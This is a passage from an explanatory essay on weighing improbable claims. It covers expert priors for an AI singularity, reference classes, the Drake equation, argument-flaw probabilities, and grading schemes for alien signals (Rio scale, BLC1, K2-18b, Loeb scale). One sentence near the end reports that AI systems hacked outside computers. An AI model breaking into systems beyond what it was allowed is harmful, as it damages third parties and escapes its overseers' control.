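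A causal model breaks an event into steps, each with its own probability. Good's feedback loop and Chalmers's premises do this for the singularity, although the probability of each step still comes largely from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such judgements by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned NASA of danger without data from large statistical trials. People deciding whether to act have to work with rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair defence of using expert opinion, at least from experts with a good record on similar questions.

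*Replications in Comparative Cognition* cites research in which groups of experts, using forecasts and prediction markets, were surprisingly good at identifying findings that would fail to replicate. So a judgement made before new evidence arrives can be more than prejudice. But those experts were judging ordinary experiments, many of which other scientists could repeat within months, and nobody can check a prior probability for the singularity that way.

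### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases that someone treats as similar to a new one. An AI singularity fits into several, and these lead to very different answers.

| Reference class | What its record suggests | The question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prophecies | The prediction is almost certainly wrong | Whether to trust someone who announces the event |
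| New technologies | Some have large effects, often over decades | How fast machines will change society |
| Species that met a more capable one | Serious harm is common and extinction is possible | What happens if machines outdo people |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* argues against predictions of both AI doom and AI utopia on the grounds that people have predicted the end of the world throughout history and have always been wrong. It concludes that, without extraordinary evidence, the safest bet is that the world will stay much as it is. This is a good argument against believing the next person who names a date. It is much weaker as an estimate of the danger, partly because nobody would be left to record a prophecy of extinction that came true, so all the recorded ones would be failures whether the danger had been large or small.

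People who worry about AI often prefer the third class. Dodos died out soon after people reached their island, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. But dogs and rats have benefited from living with people. These cases also begin after a more capable being has arrived, so they can't show that one will. And animals evolved to compete for food and territory, while machines may or may not compete with people for anything.

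Much of the disagreement between people who use different reference classes disappears once they say which question they are answering. Someone can consistently think that most announcements of a singularity are worthless, that AI will change the economy over decades, and that a machine more capable than people would be dangerous.

Deming gives an example of a class of observations that misleads because its members have the wrong cause in common. Before aeroplanes, people had seen countless objects heavier than air fall. Those observations were poor evidence against a flying machine, since stones don't have engines or wings. He takes the point too far in discussing cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can produce heat at low temperatures. On his account, if an experimenter changes even one condition, all earlier failures no longer count, and a single success makes the evidence one to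 zero in favour. Every new experiment differs from earlier ones in some way, so nobody would have any relevant experience under this rule. The earlier failures should count for less if the change affects something that matters to the outcome.

Forecasters can constrain their choice of class in the same way, by grouping cases according to what causes the outcome and choosing the class before they know what answer it gives. They should count successes as well as failures. The class "failed prophecies" breaks that rule because it leaves out every prediction that came true. A fairer class would be predictions of unprecedented technology, which includes the atomic bomb as well as many machines that nobody built. If several classes remain reasonable, a forecaster can work out the answer for each and report the range, even if it is wide.

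First contact has the same problem. No announced signal has held up so far, which suggests a very low chance that the next one will. Earth, the only habitable planet anyone knows well, has a technological species, which might suggest a high chance that other habitable planets do too. But people could ask the question only on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so they would find a technological species on their own planet even if there were no others in the universe.

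### The Drake equation

The usual causal model for first contact is an equation by Frank Drake, the astronomer who later suggested the committee on SETI terms. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. fl is the share of those habitable planets on which life begins, fi is the share of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, and fc is the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

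Astronomers know R and fp fairly well, but nobody knows fl, because nobody knows how life began. Writers usually still choose a single best guess for each term and multiply them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, collected dozens of published estimates, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations. Of these, 64% were above 100, which makes it puzzling that astronomers have found nobody. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?"

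Sandberg and colleagues think that using a single guess for each factor creates most of the puzzle, and they illustrate this with an invented example. In it, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best single guess for each factor is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and an empty galaxy is almost impossible, with a chance of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

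The researchers then had a computer choose each factor at random from its range, many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs.

The difference arises because a few low factors can leave the galaxy empty. If four of the nine were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilisations would drop from 100 to less than one. The average over all the runs is still 100, but only because some combinations give thousands of civilisations. In half of the runs, the expected number is below about nine. Someone who says "we should expect 100 civilisations" is therefore right about the average, but would be wrong to find an empty galaxy astonishing.

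Sandberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with ranges for the actual Drake factors. They gave their estimate of the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because scientists don't know how improbable the necessary chemistry is. The average number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that people are alone in the Milky Way at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%.

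These figures don't account for astronomers having found no other civilisation, so the researchers updated them with Bayes's rule. The size of the update depends on what was observed. A search of 1,000 stars that found no civilisation raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%, because such a search would probably find nothing even in a galaxy with many civilisations. If no civilisation has ever spread across the galaxy and settled nearby, the chance rises to 99.6%. The likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of being alone, is barely above 1 for the search and about 230 for the absence of settlers. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 39% to 85%, depending on the observation.

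The 52% is an estimate that depends heavily on how the researchers represented their uncertainty about the origin of life. They centred that uncertainty on one origin of life per habitable planet and allowed for an error of tens of orders of magnitude in either direction, so nearly half of the probability fell on scenarios in which almost all habitable planets are lifeless. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they got a 41% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. A biologist with good reasons to think that life starts easily could use the same method and get a much lower figure. The researchers' more secure result is that current knowledge does not justify confidence that the galaxy is either full of civilisations or empty.

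In a chain of reasoning about AI, the usual mistake is instead to treat related steps as independent. There is one Earth rather than 100 billion stars, so multiplying the average chance of each step gives the right answer if the steps are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose an intelligence explosion needs three things to go a certain way, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the combined chance is 12.5%. If one underlying fact settles all three, such as whether research gets easier or harder as machines improve, the combined chance is 50%. A sceptic can make the explosion look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and treating them all as independent.

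### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", and then apply a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and this is the only number that a safety report gives. Suppose that a report puts it at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total is

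0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases. Experts can also leave something important out of a model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

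The method can be tested on official reassurances about particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the planet. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It relied on Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers would find that their planet had survived even if most planets had not. Their corrected calculation gave a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was right although the argument for it was faulty.

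*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability that it would produce a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, that figure could be right only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 10⁻³⁷, and nobody knows enough to claim that. The published analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings was more careful. It gave no number and offered three arguments in sequence. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should still be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes would have shown their effects elsewhere in nature. If that argument failed too, the long lives of dense stars would rule out black holes that could consume Earth quickly. All three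 arguments have to fail before there is a danger, so together they are much more reassuring than one argument with a tiny probability attached.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If the reader had put it at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would have made no difference. Some people object that the formula could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. A high value for P(X|not A) needs a plausible mechanism, such as Good's feedback loop, although people disagree about whether that loop would work.

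The formula lowers extreme alarm in the same way. Suppose someone argues that AI is 99% certain to destroy humanity. A reader who gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the danger at 5%, should arrive at 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 43%, which is still frightening but far below 99%. A small chance of error hardly changes a forecast of 10%, so the correction matters most to people who say "certainly" or "never".

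A possible flaw also limits how much evidence a detection can provide. Suppose astronomers calculate that random noise would produce a certain radio signal once in a trillion times. If there is also a 1% chance that an unknown transmitter on Earth would produce it, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 100. That would raise a prior probability of one in a million to only about one in 10,000. The astronomers would learn far more by looking for the transmitter than by reducing the noise.

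### Deming's objection

Deming argues that Sagan's slogan does harm because Sagan never defined "extraordinary." He says this lets scientists apply the word to any idea the majority dislikes and then demand a standard of proof that they don't apply to their own work. His example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. Its supporters pointed to glass and carbon spherules, iridium and signs of widespread fires in layers of that age. Two critics called it an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" reduced science's credibility. Deming is right that this warning doesn't rebut the physical evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

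Other scientists have also found "extraordinary" hard to define. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Marco Zorzi writes that a report of honeybees doing arithmetic seemed interesting to him but not extraordinary, because he already knew of work in which simple artificial neural networks developed basic number skills. The word can also mean merely astonishing. IAI TV's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example that everyone regularly inhales molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This follows from the size of the atmosphere and some school chemistry, so anyone who knows the chemistry should give it a high prior.

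Deming's remedy is to follow Hume in calling a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict that specific claim. If people have seen lead fall a million times, he says, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead can float. This test is precise, but it counts observations without considering their quality. One public flight of an aeroplane that engineers were free to inspect would be better evidence than a million anecdotes.

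The odds form answers much of the objection. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. The same standard applies to every claim, as Deming wants, and a new idea doesn't get a low prior merely for being new. The odds form also shows where two people disagree. Suppose one scientist gives a claim a prior of 1% and another gives it one in a million. Evidence with a ratio of 1,000 raises the first scientist's probability to 91% and the second's to only 0.1%, although both have reasoned correctly. A ratio of a billion would raise both above 99.8%.

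Bayes' theorem doesn't determine who has the better prior. An orthodox scientist can protect a favourite theory by assigning a tiny prior to its rival, and the calculation will still be valid. In 1808, when many educated people still doubted that stones fell from the sky, Thomas Jefferson asked for proofs "proportioned to their difficulty". Meteorites are real, and his demand was reasonable only as long as the doubters were willing to look at the stones. Likewise, critics of the singularity, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, can reasonably ask for strong evidence only if they are willing to examine it. A critic who rejects a claim as extraordinary should say roughly how improbable it is, what reference class or causal model supports that estimate, and what observation would change the verdict.

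## How reports of alien intelligence are checked and graded

SETI researchers have agreed in advance how to check a possible alien signal, how to score it and whom to tell. Astrobiologists, who look for life of any kind, have a similar list of questions. All these guidelines are voluntary. Researchers have applied them to a radio signal, a gas on a distant planet and an object from another star, and all three became less promising over time.

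### The Rio scale

In 2000 Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented a scale at a congress in Rio de Janeiro to tell the public how excited to be about a possible alien signal. Users of a later online calculator had to choose a signal's credibility from five values: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Someone who thought a claim very unlikely therefore had to call it impossible or give it a 20% chance. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018) admit in *Rio 2.0*, a revised version that Almár and Tarter helped to write, that the original scale tended to rate signals higher than SETI researchers did and that these researchers had stopped using it in recent years.

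The revision begins with vocabulary. To an astronomer, a "detection" is anything that stands out from the noise by a set amount, but most people take the word to mean a discovery. Forgan and colleagues propose five terms instead:

1. A speculative signal comes from a single instrument, and only one research group has analysed it.
2. An unverified signal also comes from a single set of instruments, but more than one group has analysed the data.
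3. A verified signal has shown up in at least one more measurement, with independent equipment.
4. A candidate signal is a verified one that the instruments demonstrably did not cause.
5. A discovery is a signal that researchers attribute to extraterrestrial intelligence with high confidence.

Most signals never get past the first two stages. Even a candidate may have a natural or human source that nobody has identified yet. Pulsars, spinning stars that emit regular radio pulses, were briefly candidates after astronomers first detected them.

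The score itself is

R = Q × δ

where Q measures how much the discovery would matter if the signal were real, and δ (delta) is the probability that it is. Q runs from 0 to 10. A source gets up to 4 points for being close and up to 4 for the prospects of communicating with it. It gets up to 2 more if the senders know about humanity, and loses a point if they seem to be extinct.

Because δ is usually tiny, the researchers convert it to a more readable number, J:

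2 log₁₀(δ) + 10 = J = A + B + C − 20

A, B and C are each scored up to a maximum of 10. A covers whether the phenomenon really happened and whether others can study it. B covers whether the instrument could have caused it, and C covers whether nature, human technology or a hoaxer could have. Each score is the logarithm of a probability, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Each two-point drop in J divides the probability by ten, so a J of 10 means certainty, 8 means 10%, 6 means 1% and 0 means one chance in 100,000.

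If many groups have observed a signal with different equipment and experts put the chance of an instrumental fault below 10%, A and B are both 10, and the rest depends on C. The last column assumes a Q of 7.

| What experts conclude about other explanations | C | J | δ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common phenomenon would explain it | 2 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.0007 |
| Only a rare or poorly understood phenomenon would explain it | 4 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.007 |
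| No known natural or human source fits | 7 | 7 | 3% | 0.2 |
| Only alien technology makes sense | 9 | 9 | 32% | 2.2 |
| It contains a message | 10 | 10 | 100% | 7 |

A signal that everyone has confirmed and nobody can explain still gets only about 3%. That is sensible, because the cause may be something natural that astronomers have yet to discover. The fourth row is harder to defend, because an R of 2 counts as "low" on the scale, yet a J of 9 is supposed to justify significant coverage in the mainstream press. A newspaper that printed only R would badly understate the importance of such a signal. Forgan and colleagues concede that the questionnaire is coarse once δ passes 10%, and they ask scientists to publish Q, J and δ along with R.

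For most signals, the risk is the opposite. Under the guidance, J scores from 1 to 4 deserve no press attention, and a 7 or 8 might justify an offbeat news item with suitable caveats. The questionnaire also subtracts a point from A if the discoverers had themselves predicted that the phenomenon would be a sign of aliens, because people tend to see what they hope to see.

### The signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

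On 29 April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was observing Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, as part of a study of stellar flares. Breakthrough Listen, a SETI project, searched the same data for narrow radio signals and found one near 982 MHz. The team called it BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1", although it did not meet the Rio 2.0 definition of a candidate because only one telescope had detected it.

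Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, explain why the signal deserved attention. It was less than 4 Hz wide, and no known natural source produces such a narrow signal. Its frequency drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet. It also lasted five hours, too long for the satellites and aircraft that usually cause false alarms. Above all, it seemed to come from one place in the sky. The telescope looked at its target star for 30 minutes at a time, with 5-minute breaks to look elsewhere, and the signal appeared only when the telescope was pointing at the star. Local interference usually appears whichever way a telescope points.

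Earlier SETI projects had mostly dealt with such signals by looking again. For BLC1 the team drew up a ten-step checklist:

| Check | Result for BLC1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Was the equipment working? | Yes |
| 2. Was there a fainter trace when the telescope pointed elsewhere? | Nothing conclusive |
| 3. Was there known interference at that frequency? | None on record, and no registered transmitter in Australia |
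| 4. Did the drift match human technology? | No vehicle, aircraft, satellite or space probe fitted |
| 5. Did the drift match motion in the target system? | Roughly the right size for Proxima's planets |
| 6. Did the telescope's archive contain the same signal? | Five fainter versions, three of them clearly interference |
| 7. Were there similar signals at other frequencies? | 36 lookalikes and 27 mirror images |
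| 8. Did they have the same cause? | Their spacing suggested so |
| 9. Were the similar signals interference? | Yes, they also appeared when the telescope pointed elsewhere |
| 10. Did the signal return? | No, in either November 2020 or April–May 2021 |

After five checks, BLC1 still looked like a possible transmission from another star. The team had ruled out a transmitter on the asteroid 2019 GG3, which was within one degree of Proxima Centauri in the sky that day, because the frequency of its signal would have drifted in the opposite direction.

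The decisive evidence came from the lookalikes, which had the same slowly curving drift as BLC1 but lay at other frequencies, and which the software had already rejected as interference. BLC1 and three of them, near 712, 856 and 1062 MHz, were whole multiples of 2.000004 MHz apart. Digital electronics often contain a clock that ticks about two million times a second. When a clock's output mixes with another radio signal inside a device, the mixing produces new signals at sums and differences of the original frequencies. BLC1 was almost certainly produced this way.

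The signal had seemed to come from the star because its strength varied and it happened to fade whenever the telescope pointed elsewhere. That coincidence would be remarkable in a signal chosen at random, but it was much less surprising here because the software had searched billions of channels and picked out the most interesting of what may have been hundreds of similar signals. Sheikh and colleagues never identified the device responsible, but they only needed to know whether the signal came from Earth, and the similar signals are strong evidence that it did. They recommend that in future two telescopes at different sites observe the same target at the same time, since local interference would rarely affect both.

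The team also scored BLC1 on the Rio scale. Q was 7, because anyone transmitting from Proxima Centauri would be close enough to answer within a few years. A was 6, B was 8 and C was 1, which gives

J = 6 + 8 + 1 − 20 = −5

But Sheikh and colleagues report a J of 0, a δ of 0.00001 and an R of 0. They took these values from the scale's online calculator and don't explain the difference. The calculator apparently turns any negative total into zero. The published questionnaire includes such a rule only for Q, but its J scale starts at 0, and according to the questionnaire the great majority of possible answers end up there. Without the adjustment, a J of −5 would give a δ of about 3 in 100 million, about 1/300 of the reported figure. R is close to zero either way, since 7 × 0.00001 is 0.00007.

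The adjustment still discards useful information. Forgan and colleagues say that J has enough range at its low end to separate sincere UFO reports from outright hoaxes, but both score zero on their questionnaire. It lists UFO sightings as an example of a known psychological effect, for which B is 0. Since A is then at most 6 for a typical sighting, even a perfect C leaves a total of −4. Sheikh and colleagues complain that people learn little from the scale about signals like BLC1, and they suggest a new one, perhaps logarithmic. J is already logarithmic, so allowing negative values would address much of their complaint.

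### What discoverers should tell the public

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, covers when a team should go public, which the Rio scale does not. Under it, discoverers should first confirm a detection, ideally with several facilities, more than one organisation and different instruments and methods. They need not reveal that they are checking a signal until they have confirmed it. If news of the check leaks, they may have to comment to stop rumours, and they should label anything speculative or unconfirmed as such. If a signal they have reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should announce that promptly and clearly.

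After confirming a detection, the discoverers should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and publish a peer-reviewed report with the underlying data. Nobody should reply to the aliens until international consultations, held through the UN and similar bodies, have led to a decision on whether to answer and what to say.

The academy first adopted such principles in 1989 and shortened them in 2010. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) write that the 2010 text dealt mainly with radio signals and predates today's social media. The new version also covers lasers, waste heat and artefacts. It adds provisions on the safety of researchers, who may decline to deal with the media themselves, and recommends expertise in communicating risk. The drafters made the wording on replies firmer in 2024 than in the 2010 declaration, then softened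 it in their August 2025 draft. They finally settled on a plain statement that no reply should be sent while consultations continue.

The declaration has moral authority at most, so someone with a powerful transmitter could ignore it without legally breaching it. The drafters decided that organisations would not sign it and that it should stand as the field's shared good practice. In August 2025 they asked more than 350 people for comments and received 30 responses, most of them favourable.

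It also fits awkwardly with Rio 2.0's advice to score a signal immediately and rescore it as data arrive. A team can follow both by keeping its early scores private and releasing them if the story leaks.

A footnote to the declaration excludes UAP in Earth's atmosphere and extraterrestrial life in general. The declaration therefore does not cover the UAP files of 2026, and a claim to have found microbes, or a gas that microbes might make, needs a different set of rules.

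### Five questions about K2-18b

Astrobiologists have been working on rules for assessing reports of life beyond Earth. In 2021 Green and colleagues called for a scale of confidence in such reports, and in 2022 a larger group led by Meadows proposed five questions for researchers to work through, more than once if necessary. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues, 2025) applies those questions to the best-known recent claim.

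K2-18b is a planet somewhat smaller than Neptune. In 2023 Madhusudhan and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to find methane and carbon dioxide in its atmosphere, along with a hint of dimethyl sulphide (DMS), a possible biosignature. In 2025 they used the telescope's MIRI instrument, which works at longer infrared wavelengths, and reported DMS, DMDS (a related gas), or both, at about 3 sigma significance.

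**Is the signal authentic?** As the planet crosses its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths, so the planet looks slightly larger at those wavelengths. The measurements are noisy, so astronomers average neighbouring rows of detector pixels in groups called bins. Stevenson and colleagues got the same spectrum as the original team when they used the same bins. But they also found that the unbinned measurements jumped by an average of 663 parts per million from one row to the next, while the features in the published spectrum were only about 250 parts per million. Bins with an odd number of rows, or with five or fewer, could create false features.

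They therefore preferred bins of eight rows, and tried all eight possible starting points. One version of the spectrum favoured DMS or DMDS, four slightly favoured chloroethane, and three favoured no gas in particular. This is why they stated that 87.5% of the analyses, seven out of eight, did not support the claim. All eight used the same observations, so the figure measures how fragile the result is, not the probability that the gas is absent.

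**Has anyone identified the gas?** Several gases absorb light at nearly the same wavelengths. When Stevenson and colleagues added data from two other Webb instruments, they confirmed the methane, but the data no longer favoured chloroethane. The combined data fitted either DMS or ethylene, a simple hydrocarbon. Other groups that reanalysed the MIRI data either found no strong statistical evidence for DMS or found that too many gases could explain the same features to identify one.

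**Could DMS form without life?** Hu and colleagues modelled the planet's chemistry and found ways it could. Astronomers have also detected DMS in a comet and in interstellar gas, where nobody thinks microbes produced it.

Life on K2-18b might produce DMS, but according to an earlier model, it would have to release about twenty times as much sulphur gas as life on Earth does before Webb could detect any DMS.

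Half of the eight analyses showed a slight statistical preference for chloroethane, which on Earth comes mostly from the chemical industry. If such a preference counted as a discovery, someone could have used those four analyses to claim that K2-18b has industry.

**Is there independent evidence?** Hu and colleagues observed four more crossings with another of Webb's instruments. They firmly detected methane and carbon dioxide and inferred that the planet's interior is rich in water, but they found only marginal evidence for DMS. The case for life is therefore not much stronger than before.

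A 3-sigma detection of DMS means that random noise would produce a signal at least that strong about 0.3% of the time if the gas were absent. It doesn't mean that there is a 99.7% chance of life. Calculating the probability that the gas is present with Bayes's rule also requires a prior, the probability assigned before the observation. Suppose that prior was 1 in 1,000 for a detectable amount of DMS. The likelihood ratio can't be more than 1 ÷ 0.0027, or about 370, so the probability rises to at most 27%. If there were then a one-in-five chance that living things had made the gas, the probability that the signal came from life would be at most about 5%. Both starting figures are invented, but the probability of life can't be calculated from the 3-sigma result without figures like them.

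Even the 0.3% figure is right only if astronomers understand the noise. Stevenson and colleagues think the MIRI features are probably "red noise", in which errors at neighbouring wavelengths are in the same direction and so look like a real absorption band. Looking for many gases also makes a chance match more likely. One group compared the planet's spectrum with 650 molecules. In 650 independent tests, chance alone would produce about two results at 3 sigma. These tests aren't independent, because many molecules absorb at similar wavelengths, but a gas picked from a long list still needs stronger evidence than one chosen beforehand.

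### The Loeb scale and 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers have found three objects that came from outside the Solar System: 'Oumuamua in 2017, Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025. The Harvard astronomer Abraham Loeb has long argued against ruling out an artificial origin for 'Oumuamua in advance. *The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025), which he wrote with two psychologists, proposes grading such objects from 0 to 10, a format borrowed from the Torino scale. Levels 0 and 1 are for ordinary natural objects, levels 2 and 3 for increasingly odd ones, and levels 5 to 7 for suspected technology. Levels 8 to 10 are for confirmed technology, ranked by the damage it would do if it hit Earth.

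An object reaches level 4 when it has several anomalies that nobody has explained well and features "weakly consistent with artificial origin". 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS received a 4, while Borisov, which behaved like a normal comet, received a 0. Level 4 is a recommendation to observe the object more closely, and Eldadi and colleagues state that it does not imply an artificial origin.

Recommending additional observations is reasonable because an interstellar object may be observable for only weeks or months, with no second chance to study it. The observations are also useful if the object is natural. Observations of the comet Borisov, for example, revealed an unusual amount of carbon monoxide, which interested comet scientists.

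The arguments for putting 3I/ATLAS at level 4 were weaker. Eldadi and colleagues pointed out that it travels within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, in the opposite direction to the planets. They put the chance of this for a random orbit at only 0.2%. An object moving in the same direction as the planets would surely have seemed just as suspicious, and counting both directions doubles the chance to 0.4%. More importantly, this is the chance of seeing the alignment if the object is natural, which, as with the 3-sigma result, is not the same as the chance that the object is natural. An astronomer who checks an object's size, spin, colour, route and timing will also usually find something improbable about it.

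The absence of gas around 3I/ATLAS was also counted as an anomaly, since the object had a visible cloud of dust. Later observations established that it was an active comet. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026) reports that it also has an unusual mixture of isotopes, consistent with formation somewhere cold and remote. This is good evidence that it is a natural comet, though an unfamiliar one.

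A numerical version of the scale did little to make the grading more objective. In *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale*, Trivedi and Loeb (2025) give an object marks from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of anomaly, add the weighted marks, and then add a little more when anomalies occur together. 3I/ATLAS scores 0.66, and anything from 0.60 up to 0.70 is level 4. But they say they chose the marks and weights to reproduce the earlier levels, so the 0.66 isn't independent support for those levels. Changing a single mark can also change an object's level. They gave 3I/ATLAS 0.70 for unexplained acceleration, the anomaly with the most weight. If they had given it 0.50, the mark for an object that accelerates like a typical comet, its total would have been 0.59, which is level 3.

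The mark for composition is also inconsistent. Trivedi and Loeb give 3I/ATLAS 0.80 because other astronomers had detected gas containing cyanide unusually far from the Sun, with very little of some other carbon compounds. In the worked example a few pages later, they give the same 0.80 for "dust but no gas". If an object gets the same mark with and without gas, the mark can't help identify it.

Other critics have questioned the argument behind the scale. Cowie, writing about 'Oumuamua in 2023, objected that an unsatisfactory natural explanation doesn't make an artificial one probable, since the artificial one may be even weaker and the right natural one may be unknown. Szocik and Loeb accept this and insist that the levels are not probabilities. They warn that presenting a score as an "alien likelihood" could cause false alarms and damage the field's credibility. They also say that an object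 should lose its special priority once natural explanations account for the observations. Even Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb, who asked in a 2025 paper whether 3I/ATLAS was alien technology, called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and acknowledged that the object was most likely natural.

Most people will hear only the score, not a footnote explaining that it isn't a probability. A 4 out of 10 sounds like a 40% chance, or at least a serious one, and the official name of level 4 includes the words "potential technosignature".

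### How much depends on the person scoring

The anthropologist John Traphagan has criticised the Rio scale as subjective. Forgan and colleagues largely agree, and accept that scoring will always involve some judgement. They tested Rio 2.0 by scoring invented signals and got fairly similar results, but note that this was unsurprising because they had all helped to write it. A proper test would need many outsiders to use the scale, but they have little reason to adopt it before it has been properly tested.

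Disagreement about a single question can change δ greatly. Suppose one expert thinks that a signal might come from a rare natural phenomenon, and another thinks that it matches nothing known. C is 4 for the first and 7 for the second, so their estimates of δ differ by a factor of about 32. The scale can't be used to determine who is right, but if both publish their answers, as Forgan and colleagues recommend, everyone can see where they disagree, and other astronomers can look for the natural phenomenon.

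Publishing the checklist answers is more useful than publishing the total score. BLC1 was evaluated with the checklist and scored afterwards. Its score of zero meant that there was no case for aliens, but the checklist also showed that the signal had passed five tests before failing, and that a search for similar signals had ruled it out. The Rio scale at least gives weak claims very low numbers, but a comet got a 4 on the Loeb scale, so anyone who reports a score needs to name the scale and explain what the number means.

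## What would show that a singularity is under way

Astronomers can check a suspected alien signal with a second telescope. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for a singularity, but the heads of several AI companies still announced one in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity" in May. Altman said in the summer that people had reached it, a few weeks after Musk said the same. According to Live Science, Musk cited AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

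### Which singularity they mean

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus replied that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the word. He argued that the singularity has not arrived under any of the definitions he tried. Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the machines off. Nobody has merged with a computer, as Kurzweil's definition requires. Good's definition requires a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, and current AI can do at most two of Marcus's ten expert tasks. Marcus also pointed to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people.

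These are good answers to anyone who says that AI has overtaken humanity. They are weaker objections to Good's feedback loop, which requires machines to be good only at AI research. A system that can't write a decent screenplay might still speed up the design of its successor. Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer word. It is also harder to test, because it doesn't specify how far off the singularity is.

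Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, "machine intelligence passes human intelligence" has no clear meaning. But a particular ability, such as finding better training methods, can still grow faster and faster. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". He treated two separate claims as one, since a feedback loop in AI research wouldn't require any machine to be conscious.

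Nick Bostrom took the claim more seriously. He compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing anything unusual. He saw "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI but thought it lacked the ability to keep learning on the job, so using it was like working with a brilliant recruit on "their first day". The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people would recognise a singularity only in hindsight. At every point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks steep and the path behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are.

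Even "recursive self-improvement", the narrower term for AI helping to produce better AI, has no settled meaning. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Musk and several others use it whenever AI helps to improve AI. Some writers reserve it for a feedback loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that produces better AI without people. On the weakest definition, it is not new. Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, points out that programmers have long used software tools to make better ones.

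### When growth runs away

A simple equation separates ordinary feedback from the runaway kind. Let A be AI capability on some scale, and suppose that

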